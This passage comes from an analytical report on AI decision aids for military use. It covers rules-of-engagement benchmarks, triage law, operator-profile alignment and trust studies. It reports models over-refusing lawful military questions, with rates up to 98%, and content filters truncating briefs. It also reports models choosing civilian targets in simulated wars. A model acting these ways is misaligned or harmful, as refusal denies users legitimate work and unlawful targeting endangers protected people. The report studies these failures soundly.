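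Drinkall acknowledges that a list in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression. The casualty figures are also rough, since each comes from three historical examples, and the study has no human players for comparison. The study shows that models can choose plainly unlawful targets and that some do so more than others, but it can't predict how often they would in a real headquarters.

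GPT-4o answered 95.4% of ARMOR's questions about the rules correctly, yet it chose a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's simulated wars. These results are compatible because a multiple-choice question makes it obvious that a rule is at stake and lists the right answer. In the simulation, the model had to recall the rule unprompted while pursuing a country's interests.

If the usual problem is that the model doesn't bring up the rule, a designer can remind it. WARBENCH found some support for this. When five of its models were set to reason in writing before answering, they often checked whether a target was protected. Compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average, and by 2.5 points for Claude Opus 4.6. This gain is useful, but most of the violations remain. The researchers suggest instructing a model to list three legal constraints before it recommends anything. For the mechanical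 rules, an ordinary program that rejects any strike inside a prohibited area would be a stronger safeguard than a reminder, provided someone has marked the area correctly.

ARMOR's and Drinkall's models are now old, and even WARBENCH's are several releases behind. The best evidence on current models comes from a test of planning, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). *MA-Bench* gave twenty models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents. The models had to write the brief in which a staff defines its problem before it plans, and a grading model compared the briefs with 1,257 requirements written by experts. The models did best at stating the limits on the mission, meeting 72% of the requirements there. Across the whole brief, they supplied 58% of the points that a single document stated outright but only 33% of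 those they had to infer.

MA-Bench doesn't test ROE decisions, and no human planners wrote briefs for comparison, but its results match the pattern in the checkpoint table. Newer models, too, handle written limits better than unwritten judgements. They also tended to treat uncertain evidence as more certain than it was. In the section of the brief that lists known facts, they made 44% of the mistakes that the experts had flagged in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as confirmed. At the checkpoint, that mistake alone could raise the estimated chance of an attack from 5% to 50%.

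### Refusing lawful questions

An aid can also fail by refusing to answer. When soldiers have nine seconds left, a refusal leaves them worse off than having no aid, because they lose time reading it.

Estimates of how often models refuse vary widely. Only six of ARMOR's models refused any questions, and the highest rate was 1.7%, for Qwen 3 Next 80B. Words such as "engage" seem to have set off some of the refusals. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, put 221 questions to 31 public models and found refusal rates from 25.8% for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. GPT-5 Mini refused 94.7% of these questions but none of ARMOR's.

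The choice of questions probably explains most of the gap. ARMOR's researchers removed violent material so that it wouldn't trigger safety filters. FitzGerald's team asked US Army veterans for realistic, common questions that a model might treat as unsafe, so high refusal rates are unsurprising. The team also works for a company that builds military models. Neither figure estimates how often a soldier's ordinary question would go unanswered. Together they show that a model can be accurate on the rules and still be useless for some legitimate military work. Developers' limits on military use may explain some of the refusals.

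WARBENCH concludes that refusal is unrelated to compliance. This looks right among the three leading models, since GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6 and complied slightly less when it did answer. Across all nine models, though, those that refused more also tended to comply more (the rank correlation is about 0.85), because the smallest models did little of either. The differences between regions are better evidence for the paper's conclusion, because a filter that tracked lawfulness would not produce them. The three leading models refused the scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the post-Soviet region, where the violence was similar.

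Asking a model to reason first may make it refuse more often. In FitzGerald's test, Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions without reasoning and 83.3% with it. That is only one model, but a designer who adds a reasoning step to improve compliance should check its effect on the refusal rate. Blocked answers also remain a problem in newer models. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's 50 briefs mid-sentence, including every brief on one of the ten crises.

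### Rules that change, rules that are secret

A model that follows every rule still needs the right set of rules, and ROE differ between theatres and can change within days. Army lawyers are taught to expect the rules to be "quite fluid" at the start of an operation and to watch the message traffic for amendments. Countries in a coalition may also interpret self-defence differently. GPPi notes that most European states base it on domestic law and read it narrowly, which can leave their soldiers less able to respond to an ambiguous threat. An aid might therefore need to give two allied soldiers at the same checkpoint different advice about the same car.

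Designers can meet much of this objection by keeping the rules outside the model, in a versioned database. The simulated checkpoint that Solanki's team built worked roughly this way. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a larger example, a tool that a driverless car can query for the current road rules. Its developers analysed all 307 British road rules and wrote them as logical statements, splitting some and leaving out those that don't apply to driverless cars. The tool can switch to another country's rules during a journey, and outsiders can test whether the car follows them without seeing its source code.

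*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) cites a project in which researchers encoded Britain's Rules of the Air and verified that an aircraft's decision-making software always followed them. Such verification requires software whose workings people can inspect. A language model is too opaque for this, so a separate program would have to check each recommendation as the model made it.

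The comparison with traffic has limits. The road-rule tool depends on reliable information from the car, and its developers say that it moves the problem of trust to the tool and its certification without solving it. Road rules are also public and change slowly, whereas an amendment to ROE may arrive overnight as a paragraph of prose that a lawyer and a programmer would have to encode correctly before the next patrol. Until they finish, the aid will apply the old rules without any warning that they are out of date. It should at least display which version of the ROE it is using and when that version took effect.

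Secrecy makes testing harder. Much of the American standing rules is classified SECRET, and mission rules often are too, so university researchers can't build a benchmark from them. This is presumably one reason ARMOR relies on a training text. Researchers could instead write realistic mock rules using public guides such as the *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, which is meant for exercises and war games as well as real operations. A system that handled many mock rule sets, including ones that contradicted its training, would probably also handle a real set loaded on a secure network, but the armed forces would still need to test it there.

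The hardest objection to answer is that ROE permit actions without requiring them. If the soldiers judge that the driver is about to attack, they may shoot, but they may also take cover, drop a barrier or pull a spike strip across the road, and the rules don't rank these options. One reply is to show the rule beside the recommendation, so that the soldiers can see what is allowed and on what condition. The wording matters, because a green label reading "fire: permitted" could easily be mistaken for advice. A more accurate display would list shooting as allowed only if the soldiers judge that the driver is hostile, and the barrier and the spike strip as allowed either way. To put one option first, the aid would need something besides the rules, such as the commander's purpose or the soldiers' own judgement.

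## Letting the operator's judgement decide only within fixed rules

The rules of engagement leave the soldiers at the checkpoint with several lawful options but don't rank them. An operator's profile can rank options but doesn't account for whether they are lawful. A designer can combine the two by first removing the options that the law or orders forbid, then using the profile to choose among the rest.

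### A constrained choice

The combined rule adds a filter to the distance calculation that ITM's developers already use:

a* = the option a in P with the smallest √ Σ (sₖ(a) − tₖ)²

P is the set of options that no binding rule forbids, sₖ(a) is option a's score on attribute k, and tₖ is the operator's target for that attribute. The aid works out P first, then measures the distance between scores and targets only for the options in P. This filter ensures that no operator profile can bring back a forbidden option, whereas a sufficiently extreme profile could still outweigh lawfulness if a designer treated it as one more attribute with a heavy weight.

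In the evacuation case, the seat adds 40 percentage points to the survival chance of B, the prisoner, and 20 to that of A, the soldier. Without a filter, the aid recommended A to Medic 1, whose affiliation target was 0.7. If the filter requires the seat to go to whoever gains most from it, P contains only B, and the aid recommends B to both medics. If A's condition then worsens and the medic estimates A's chance without the seat at 15%, A gains 45 points from the seat, and the aid recommends A even to Medic 2, whose profile is much closer to B.

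Removing options isn't quite enough, because the law on the wounded restricts the reasons for a choice as well as its result. If A and B would gain the same, both stay in P, and affiliation still decides between them. The sum therefore has to leave out every attribute that the law doesn't accept as a reason.

### The argument from Article 12

The legal case against copying some of ITM's attributes has three premises:

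1. In an armed conflict, only urgent medical reasons may decide the order in which the wounded receive treatment.
2. A casualty's unit is not an urgent medical reason, and neither is a casualty's responsibility for what happened.
3. An aid that copies an operator's affiliation focus or merit focus lets those things affect the order.

It follows that such an aid will sometimes recommend an order of treatment that the law forbids.

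The first premise closely follows the third paragraph of Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention. If too many wounded from both sides arrive at once, doctors should start with those whom delay could kill or harm. The article also protects soldiers in the care of their own army, so it still applies when no prisoners are present.

Article 10 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, is broader and bans any distinction among the wounded on grounds other than medical ones. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but the same ban appears as Rule 110 in a study of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Centre for Military Ethics quotes Rule 110 in a teaching case on triage. The International Committee of the Red Cross also states in its casebook that nationality doesn't justify priority in treatment.

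Other rules largely extend the same principle to evacuation. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law lists a duty to collect and evacuate the wounded without adverse distinction whenever circumstances permit. NATO's *Military Healthcare Ethics* (2025) makes clinical need "the principal factor" in the priority, timing and means of evacuation. That wording leaves room for other factors, and NATO lets a casualty's population group affect the destination. The soldier and the prisoner might therefore go to different hospitals, but that doesn't justify making the prisoner wait longer.

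The second premise is simplest for nationality, which Article 12 names among the forbidden distinctions. Affiliation focus could also favour one platoon over another in the same army, but platoon membership isn't a medical reason. Merit isn't on Article 12's list, but the article's third paragraph excludes it by allowing only medical reasons. The setting that Ravichandran and colleagues used to move the thief down the queue could, in a war, put a wounded bomber behind victims with lighter injuries.

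The third premise needs a qualification. A loyal profile does no harm when the medic's comrade is also the more urgent case. The aid recommends something unlawful only when affiliation changes the order of treatment, which is also the only time affiliation makes a difference.

ITM studies decisions that have no right answer. On affiliation and merit the law supplies one, at least whenever the casualties' medical needs differ.

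Armed forces may still consider a patient's group when deciding whom to admit to a military hospital. Their medical rules of eligibility set out which groups, such as allied troops, contractors or local civilians, can use it. NATO requires complete impartiality among patients once they qualify, and it normally requires emergency treatment for anyone with a life-threatening condition, within the resources available. Some forces might also want to keep beds empty for a coming operation, but according to the Centre for Military Ethics, only a military commander with legal advice can decide that military necessity requires this. So even where group membership may lawfully matter, the decision belongs in a commander's rules rather than a medic's profile.

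### Research and existing loyalties

ITM's defenders can reasonably reply that measuring a preference doesn't commit anyone to fielding a system that follows it. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the British defence laboratory Dstl, describes ITM as fundamental research. Dstl ran its own trials with ITM's methods in October 2025, covering merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life. Researchers who want to know whether similarity affects delegation need attributes on which medics differ, and loyalty is an obvious candidate.

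This defence of the experiments is sound, but McVay and colleagues also list possible uses in military medicine, including as an emergency back-up or a force multiplier. A fielded aid without affiliation and merit would differ from the one in the experiments, so its developers would have to test again whether medics want to use it.

The other reply is that medics have these loyalties with or without an aid. In *Caring for Compatriots*, Gross (2015) reports that American medics justify treating fellow soldiers first with the words "Because he's our brother". He considers this always morally understandable, though he thinks medics should help enemies in emergencies. He argues that in some cases there are solid moral grounds for treating comrades first, regardless of how severe anyone's wounds are.

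Armies, however, train medics to resist this tendency. NATO expects them to treat an enemy before a close friend if the enemy's need is greater. An aid that copied the tendency would work against that training and could make a private preference look like official advice. An aid could instead use the measurements to counter the tendency. For a medic who scores high on affiliation, it could show the survival estimates more prominently when it recommends sending a prisoner first.

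### Treating the lightly wounded first

A harder question is whether a medic may give priority to soldiers who can soon fight again. Butler (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations*, describes growing support for this practice, called situational, reverse or tactical triage. Support is growing because of the kind of war Western armies now expect. Wissemann (2023), in *Large-Scale Combat Operations Will Bring New Medical Ethics Challenges*, declares the "golden hour" dead, meaning medics can no longer count on getting casualties to surgery within about an hour when the enemy can keep aircraft away.

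Butler argues that winning as fast as possible heals the most people in the long run. He concedes that the practice seems to conflict with humanitarian law, and adds that it is easier to justify in a just war. That condition is moral rather than legal, because Article 12 protects the wounded equally, whichever side has the better cause.

Hurst and Ray (2024), in *Reassessing reverse triage in future conflict*, call reverse triage "potentially incongruent" with humanitarian law. They note that military doctrine doesn't make clear when it would be appropriate or what steps medics would follow, and they worry about its effect on medics and unit morale. Only three documented cases might count as reverse triage: the German army's priority for lightly wounded soldiers in the Second World War, the selective use of penicillin in the same war, and one report from the Falklands.

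Part of the disagreement comes from the name "reverse triage". An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, uses it to mean limiting treatment of the casualties least likely to survive, so that the same supplies can save more people. NATO accepts something similar after a medical commander declares a mass-casualty situation. Medics then aim to do "the most for the most", which still ranks casualties by medical benefit. Flying out C, the machine-gunner with the dislocated shoulder, is different because C will survive anyway. NATO treats pressure to put such casualties first as a conflict of loyalties, and its general rule for those conflicts is that clinical need decides.

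The Cove also discusses a version that is harder to classify. During a long shortage, a hospital might cap the blood any one casualty can receive or the days they can spend on a ventilator. The reason is medical, but the cap limits a current patient's treatment to save resources for later casualties who may never arrive.

Supporters of return-to-duty triage can argue that it protects the wounded too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 casualties are at the aid post and half would die if the enemy overran it. If C's return to the gun cuts the chance of the post being overrun from 10% to 5%, it saves 0.05 × 30 × 0.5 = 0.75 lives on average. C has an 80% chance of getting back in time, which lowers the figure to 0.6, still more than the 0.4 that B's seat would save.

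The argument uses the right measure, but it probably doesn't satisfy the law. Rule 110 bases care on what each casualty's condition requires, but C gets the seat because C can fire a machine gun. Nobody at the aid post could confidently distinguish 10% from 5% either. *Ethical Dilemmas Faced by Military Health Personnel During High-Intensity Conflict* argues that the treaties' criteria are insufficient because medics in such a war may have to consider a patient's status. If so, states have reason to reconsider the rule, but this doesn't show that the rule already allows exceptions. Public acceptance is also uncertain, according to RUSI's *How Would the UK’s Healthcare System Cope with War?*.

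The law as now written seems to forbid giving C priority over a more urgent casualty, although some military ethicists disagree. A decision aid shouldn't base its answer on a medic's profile, and a commander's order can't settle the matter if the law forbids the practice.

### Which attributes can stay

The table sorts ITM's attributes, including several from its early studies, by how they fit the law on the wounded. Some placements are debatable.

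| Attribute | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation focus | Excluded | A casualty's unit is not a medical reason |
| Merit focus, moral desert | Excluded | Blame for an injury is not a medical reason |
| Fairness | Fixed at the high end | The law already requires equal treatment across groups |
| Risk aversion | Open | It affects how a medic acts on uncertain medical evidence |
| Search or stay, continuing care | Open | Medics must both find and treat the wounded, and the law doesn't divide their time |
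| Personal safety | Open | The law doesn't set an exact level of danger that a medic must accept |
| Utilitarianism, volume of life | Open in mass-casualty events, disputed elsewhere | Saving the most people can conflict with treating the most urgent first |
| Quality of life | Disputed | A prognosis is medical, but a view about which lives are worth more is not |
| Concern for the mission | Disputed, probably excluded | It can put return to duty ahead of urgency |
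| Protocol focus | Depends on the rule | A medic may depart from some rules but not others |

A lawful profile can still let the medic's risk aversion decide between patients. Suppose the medic sees an 80% probability that A's chance without the seat has fallen to 15%, and a 20% probability that it is still 40%. A's expected gain is then 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 20 = 40 points, the same as B's. B's gain is a firm estimate, while A's could be either 45 or 20, so a cautious medic would send B and a bolder one would send A. Both would be relying only on medical evidence, and an aid could follow either without using anything that Article 12 excludes.

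An attribute left to the operator's judgement can also reintroduce one that the rules exclude. A medic might cross a field under fire for a comrade but not for a prisoner. If the aid learned how to weigh personal safety from decisions like these, its advice would favour comrades even though it had no setting for affiliation. Developers can check for this by keeping the medical facts the same and swapping the uniforms. If the recommendation changes, affiliation is still influencing it.

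### When medical needs are equal

Someone who accepts all this might still think that loyalty can break a tie. Bobier and Hurst (2024), in *Battlefield Triage*, consider a military doctor on a remote island who has time to stabilise only one of two casualties, a compatriot and an enemy with similar abdominal gunshot wounds. Critics of favouritism appeal to the equal worth of patients and to public trust in medicine. Its defenders compare comrades to a family, whose members owe each other more than they owe strangers.

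Bobier and Hurst think both sides wrongly assume there is a blameless choice. They call the case a moral tragedy, in which a good doctor will regret either decision. They still conclude that solidarity within the group gives the doctor a convincing reason to treat the compatriot.

Article 12 doesn't say whom a doctor should treat first when two casualties have equal medical needs. A supporter of national tie-breaks could argue that the third paragraph doesn't settle the order, because no medical reason puts either casualty first. But the second paragraph still prohibits adverse distinctions based on nationality, and leaving an enemy to die for being an enemy looks like such a distinction.

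A random draw avoids that distinction. Bobier and Hurst object that a lottery may not save the most lives or support the war effort. The first objection fails in a true tie, because either choice saves the same number of lives on average. The second repeats the argument for return-to-duty triage. An aid could report the tie and offer to draw at random. Many medics would find this cold, but it would treat the two casualties as equals.

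The point matters for ITM because the question about affiliation in the British trials was posed "with all injuries being comparable". An aid that used affiliation only in such cases would be much milder than one that sent A ahead of B even though B would gain more. It would still seem to break the rule, although the argument against it is weaker than when needs differ.

### Who decides how much is left open

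Real medical estimates are rough, so an aid needs a margin within which it treats two casualties as equal. The size of that margin determines how much the operator's profile can decide. Suppose the gains from a seat are spread evenly between 0 and 50 percentage points, and the aid compares two randomly chosen casualties.

| Margin for treating gains as equal | Share of pairs left to the profile |
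|---|---|
| 0 points | almost none |
| 5 points | 19% |
| 10 points | 36% |
| 25 points | 75% |

With no margin, the combined position is hardly different from alignment to a protocol. With a margin of 25 points, it is mostly alignment to the operator, and even the original A and B count as equal. "The law first, then the operator" can therefore describe very different aids, depending on the size of the margin, which neither the law nor the operator provides.

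The filter also needs a definition of "urgent medical reasons". It could prioritise the casualty in most danger or the one who would benefit most. In the original evacuation case, B comes first either way, but a casualty who is almost certain to die can be in the most danger and have the least to gain.

These choices shouldn't be left to a programmer by default. The Cove argues that both the medical and command chains should endorse ethical guidance before a war, so that clinicians don't have to work it out case by case. NATO recommends that clinicians, legal advisers and representatives of the command consider complex problems together. Such a group could set the margin, check which past or simulated cases that margin would leave to the operator, and adjust it. Its members might still disagree about the margin, but it would be an explicit number that they could all see.

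The margin should reflect the accuracy of the medical estimates. If they are typically off by five points, a five-point margin is reasonable. Choosing 25 points because medics dislike being overruled would let that dislike outweigh medical evidence.

### Limits and defaults

Tight rules also cause problems when experienced medics have good reason to depart from a protocol. An aid that treated every line of SALT as binding would add to the delays and confusion that *Triage in Action* attributes to triage practices that don't suit real operations. The designer therefore has to separate binding limits from defaults.

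| Rule | How the aid should treat it | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Limit | Nobody can authorise a breach |
| Rules of engagement | Limit, with the exception for self-defence built in | A commander with the authority to amend the rule |
| Triage protocol | Default, unless an order makes it binding | The medic, for a clinical reason |

With a default, the aid puts the protocol's answer first but lets the medic choose another and record why. The medic can override a default because "A's breathing has got worse", but not because "A is one of ours", since a limit rules that reason out. A dishonest medic could enter the first reason while acting on the second, but would have to make a specific medical claim that a colleague could check against the casualty's condition.

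A medic under fire can't write a long explanation, so the aid could accept a spoken phrase or a choice from a short list and ask for details later. NATO recommends formally recording complex and contentious decisions wherever possible. According to The Cove, doctors who withhold treatment to save supplies should document that reason plainly.

Misclassifying a rule is harmful in either direction. If designers code a limit as a default, an operator in a hurry can override the Geneva Conventions. If they code a default as a limit, the aid will keep recommending the wrong casualty for treatment even after the medic has seen the mistake.

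If the rules remove every option, the aid should relax the defaults, starting with the least important, but keep the limits. If no option remains even then, someone has probably entered a rule or a fact incorrectly, since leaving both casualties untreated is rarely lawful. An advisory aid can show the operator which rule removed which option. If the operator has delegated the decision to the aid, it should stop and hand the decision back, which works only if someone is still close enough to make it.

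## Whether matching the operator brings trust and better decisions

The case for using operator profiles, even within fixed rules, rests largely on ITM's idea that people delegate more readily to an aid that decides as they do. The programme's experiments give this idea modest support. They have hardly tested whether matching also improves decisions, and results from the few outside studies that measured performance are not encouraging.

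### Early results with medics and civilians

Cohn and colleagues first tested whether matching builds trust in their study with 32 participants, who saw triage decisions by several anonymous decision-makers without knowing whether these were people or software. The participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker and whether they would delegate similar decisions to it. The ratings didn't rise significantly with the alignment score, either for volume of life or for quality of life.

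The next study made the severity of the injuries clearer and also showed participants the options that each decision-maker had rejected. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but it did so for quality of life only after the team rescored the same data with its calibrated profiles.

The rescoring matters because the researchers already knew which result was missing when they chose the new method. Anyone who tries enough reasonable methods will get a significant result by luck. With four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Tests on the same data overlap, so the true figure here is probably lower. A more accurate profile should reveal a link that measurement error had hidden, which is a good argument for the new method, but the data that prompted the change can't also confirm it.

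Five of the same researchers also worked on a simpler experiment, reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 263 civilians with no medical training, most of them recruited through Reddit. Each participant made a series of triage decisions, then saw a synthetic decision-maker face similar casualties and make either the same kind of choice or the opposite one.

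When a decision-maker made the same choice as the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. At that ratio, if half of the participants would call a decision-maker that disagreed with them trustworthy, about 65% would call one that agreed trustworthy. The correlations between agreement and trust were small, at .22 for the 45 participants from Amazon's MTurk and .15 for the 218 from Reddit.

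Some participants also saw explanations for the choices. Smith's team concludes that these helped most when people already agreed with the decision-maker, but its estimates don't support this. No effect of explanation was statistically significant, and agreement made the most difference to people who saw no explanation (an odds ratio of about 2.6). If the explanations had any effect, they may have slightly reduced the effect of disagreement.

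### Sixty-four military participants

The best evidence for ITM's hypothesis comes from McVay and colleagues, who tested the people most likely to use such an aid. They recruited 75 participants from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and report results for 64. After each participant answered the probes, the researchers picked which of the available profiles fitted that person best and worst. The participant then rated decisions made by two aids, one aligned to each profile, and by the baseline model.

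Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of .22 when the aid matched a single attribute and .23 when it matched several. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. When participants had to choose between the aligned aid and the baseline, they delegated 85% of decisions to the aligned one.

These numbers look hard to reconcile. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that it accounts for, so .22 means that alignment explains only about 5% of the variation in trust. An invented example shows how this can go with a strong preference. Three medics rate two aids out of ten:

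| | Trust in the baseline | Trust in the aligned aid |
|---|---|---|
| Medic 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Medic 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Medic 3 | 7 | 8 |

All three medics prefer the aligned aid, so they would pick it in every forced choice. Yet the correlation between the type of aid and the rating is only .20, because ratings differ much more between medics than between the two aids. A forced choice removes the differences between medics, since each medic judges both aids by their own standard. The low correlation means that an alignment score is a poor predictor of how much a particular medic will trust an aid. It does not show that medics are indifferent to matching.

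The results are mixed when measured against DARPA's goals. The 85% preference equals the Phase 2 goal, but the correlations are less than half the Phase 2 goal of .5 and also below the Phase 1 goal of .3.

The unaligned baseline was also a weak comparison. The 85% doesn't show whether medics would prefer a matching aid to one that follows SALT or to one that decides like a typical experienced medic, which are the alternatives an army would consider.

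Further ITM work points the same way. Summerville, Marti and colleagues presented an early validation of the method, *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*, at a conference in May 2025. Summerville was also on McVay's team, so this paper is not an independent replication. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, whose title gives its conclusion, appeared in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in October 2025.

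The British trials could come closer to one, although they used DARPA's hardware and methods. In October 2025, Dstl tested participants at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton, first with desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. An AI played a lead medic who was either aligned or misaligned with the participant. The participant then decided whether to delegate to that medic. Dstl hopes that greater confidence in delegating will let medics triage larger groups faster. It described the trials in March 2026 but released no results.

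### When people can refuse

In the British trials, participants learned that the medic was an AI only after the exercise. Cohn's participants didn't know either. Hiding this makes sense in an experiment on matching because it keeps people's feelings about AI out of the ratings. But an army could hardly hide it from medics who used the aid at work, so the experiments may overstate how readily those medics would delegate to it.

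A forced choice has a similar effect, because nobody can answer "neither". Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), however, allowed refusal in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured the values of 121 British and American adults and built three AI advisers for each person. One recommended what the person's values favoured, for reasons the person shared. Another made the same recommendation for reasons the person didn't share, and the third used the person's own reasons to recommend the opposite. Participants read all three advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's party or prepare for work.

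When participants chose whom to ask for advice, they picked the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases. The fully matching one got 31%. Then they considered using the advisers for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates:

| Role of the AI | Share of choices rejecting all three advisers |
|---|---|
| Giving advice | 12% |
| Drafting a message for the person to review | 27% |
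| Acting on the person's behalf | 38% |

For the new tasks, preferences moved towards the fully matching adviser, but no adviser was significantly more popular than the others. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse advice or a draft. If medics behave similarly, those with the strongest values may be the least willing to use the aid, even though a personal profile should matter most for them.

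The dilemmas were far removed from combat. The researchers also used a questionnaire to infer which choice each person's values favoured, so the "opposite" recommendation may sometimes have been what the person wanted. Even so, the result suggests that a good adviser and a good delegate may need different kinds of alignment. For example, an adviser to a loyal medic might usefully recommend sending the prisoner, because treating prisoners decently helps protect captured comrades.

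### Trust and trustworthiness

An operator's trust in an aid is different from the aid's trustworthiness, which depends on how well it decides. ITM's experiments measure trust and willingness to delegate, but not survival, medical errors or how long casualties wait.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) uses Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between first-order and second-order decisions. A first-order decision is the choice itself, such as which casualty gets the helicopter seat. A second-order decision is about how to make that choice, such as by following a rule or delegating. McVay's team has shown that matching affects medics' second-order decisions, but whether those medics delegated wisely depends on what would have happened to the casualties.

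People can trust software more when it agrees with them, even if it is no more reliable. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 people talked to AI assistants with assigned opinions and personalities. They found assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy, more competent and more persuasive. A medic could therefore overestimate the medical skill of an aid that matches their values. Matching personalities had little or no effect, and introverts rated introverted assistants as less trustworthy and less competent. Some kinds of similarity therefore don't build trust, which may be one reason ITM has had trouble settling on a list of attributes.

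Researchers can check whether trust is deserved when questions have right answers. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared physicians' reliance on a model with the correctness of its answers. For the model they relied on most, an agentic version of OpenAI's o3, over-reliance (relying on the model when it was wrong) was 23.9% and aversion (not relying on it when it was right) was 4.6%. More trust would have reduced aversion but probably increased over-reliance, which was already the larger problem.

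A trial can measure the consequences of choices between values, although ITM's supporters can fairly argue that such choices have no right answers and so no error rate. In the evacuation case, sending the prisoner saves more people on average, whatever anyone thinks of loyalty. A trial can count survivors without claiming that their number is all that matters.

### Studies that measured performance

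Lee (2024), in *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, gave 132 people a simplified triage task. Each participant chose 13 of 20 patients to treat, trying to collect as many points as possible while obeying a rule about the balance between two kinds of points. A collaborator then offered a solution, and participants could accept it or keep their own. Of the 66 participants whose collaborator followed the task's goals, 39 accepted, compared with none of the 66 whose collaborator broke the rule.

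Participants with an aligned collaborator also did better, with 44 finishing with the best possible solution, compared with eight in the other group. But the aligned collaborator always offered the best solution, and the misaligned one visibly incurred a penalty. Anyone who could compare the totals had a reason to accept the aligned collaborator's solution and reject the other's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared goals from that of a better answer.

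"Aligned" also meant aligned with the instructions, so Lee's collaborator is closer to an aid that follows doctrine than to one that follows its operator. Forty-two participants pursued their own goals, and 38 of these put the sickest patients first. They averaged about 146 points out of a possible 153. By the task's scoring they made worse decisions, but several of them thought that severity should always come first in medicine. Any trial of "better decisions" has this problem, because someone must choose what counts as better.

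Of the 39 who accepted, 24 had a collaborator described as human and 15 had one described as automated. The difference was not significant in Lee's test, but it adds to the doubt about experiments that hide the AI.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Shi and co-authors, 2023) came closest to separating trust from performance. In the study, 54 students each played a soldier searching 40 sites for gunmen. At each site, a robot recommended either going straight in or waiting about 15 seconds for an armoured robot. Going in unprotected saved time but reduced the soldier's health if a gunman was there, so the best choice depended partly on how the student weighed health against time.

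Each student completed three missions, each with a different version of the robot. One version used fixed priorities, and another learned the student's priorities but kept recommending according to its own. The third, adaptive version learned the student's priorities and adopted them. In the first experiment, the robot started with a good estimate of the student's priorities based on earlier participants. In the second, it started with no such information.

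| | Fixed | Learned only | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| First experiment: team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| Second experiment: average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Second experiment: team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

In the second experiment, adapting the robot to the student's priorities raised trust by about half. Students followed its recommendation at an average of 35.6 of the 40 sites, up from 28.2 when its priorities were fixed, and they found the work less demanding. They also believed they were performing better, but their measured performance did not improve significantly. This was even though the researchers scored each mission by the student's own stated priorities, which should have favoured a robot that shared them.

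*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), which also covers the second experiment, offers a likely explanation. Students usually had enough information to decide for themselves, so they acted much the same whatever the robot recommended, and the adaptive robot agreed with them more often. The paper also questions whether a person's values are always the best for a team's task. It concludes from simulations that fully matching an extremely risk-averse person may reduce both performance and trust.

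A sample of 24 students is too small to rule out a useful gain in performance. Performance was nearly six points higher with the adaptive robot than with the fixed one, but individual scores varied so widely that the difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that trust can rise a lot without a comparable rise in performance, though the evidence that performance doesn't rise at all is weak.

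The first experiment may matter more for the choice between operator and doctrine. When the robot started from a good estimate of what students in general wanted, adapting to each student did not increase trust. Students even said they would rely less on the adaptive robot than on the fixed one. Bhat and Shi suggest this may be because the adaptive robot was harder to predict. If medics are as alike as these students, an aid aligned to the typical medic could win as much trust as a personal one, without individual profiles. But experienced medics probably differ more than students at one university, and ITM chose its attributes because medics disagree about them.

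### When accuracy outweighs agreement

People often delegate to experts whose values differ from their own, such as a financial adviser who charges more than they would like to pay. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when this is rational. They consider how accurate the delegate's beliefs are, how closely its values match those of the person delegating, and its reach (the options and problems it has access to).

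In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so on her own she always opens it. She could instead let Bob decide, since he can rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box. But he values the contents either 4 points more or 3 points less than Alice does, with equal probability. Over the twelve equally likely cases, letting Bob decide earns Alice an average of 23/12, or about 1.92. His extra knowledge almost makes up for his different values, but Alice does slightly better alone.

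In a second example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would never open it, because its average value is −$12.50. Bob can again rule out one wrong value, and he is more cautious about large sums than Alice. He opens the box in half the cases and earns her about $23 on average, so she should delegate to him despite their different attitudes to risk. Herrmann's team adds a $50 fee and still recommends delegating, but any fee above that average gain would give Alice an expected loss.

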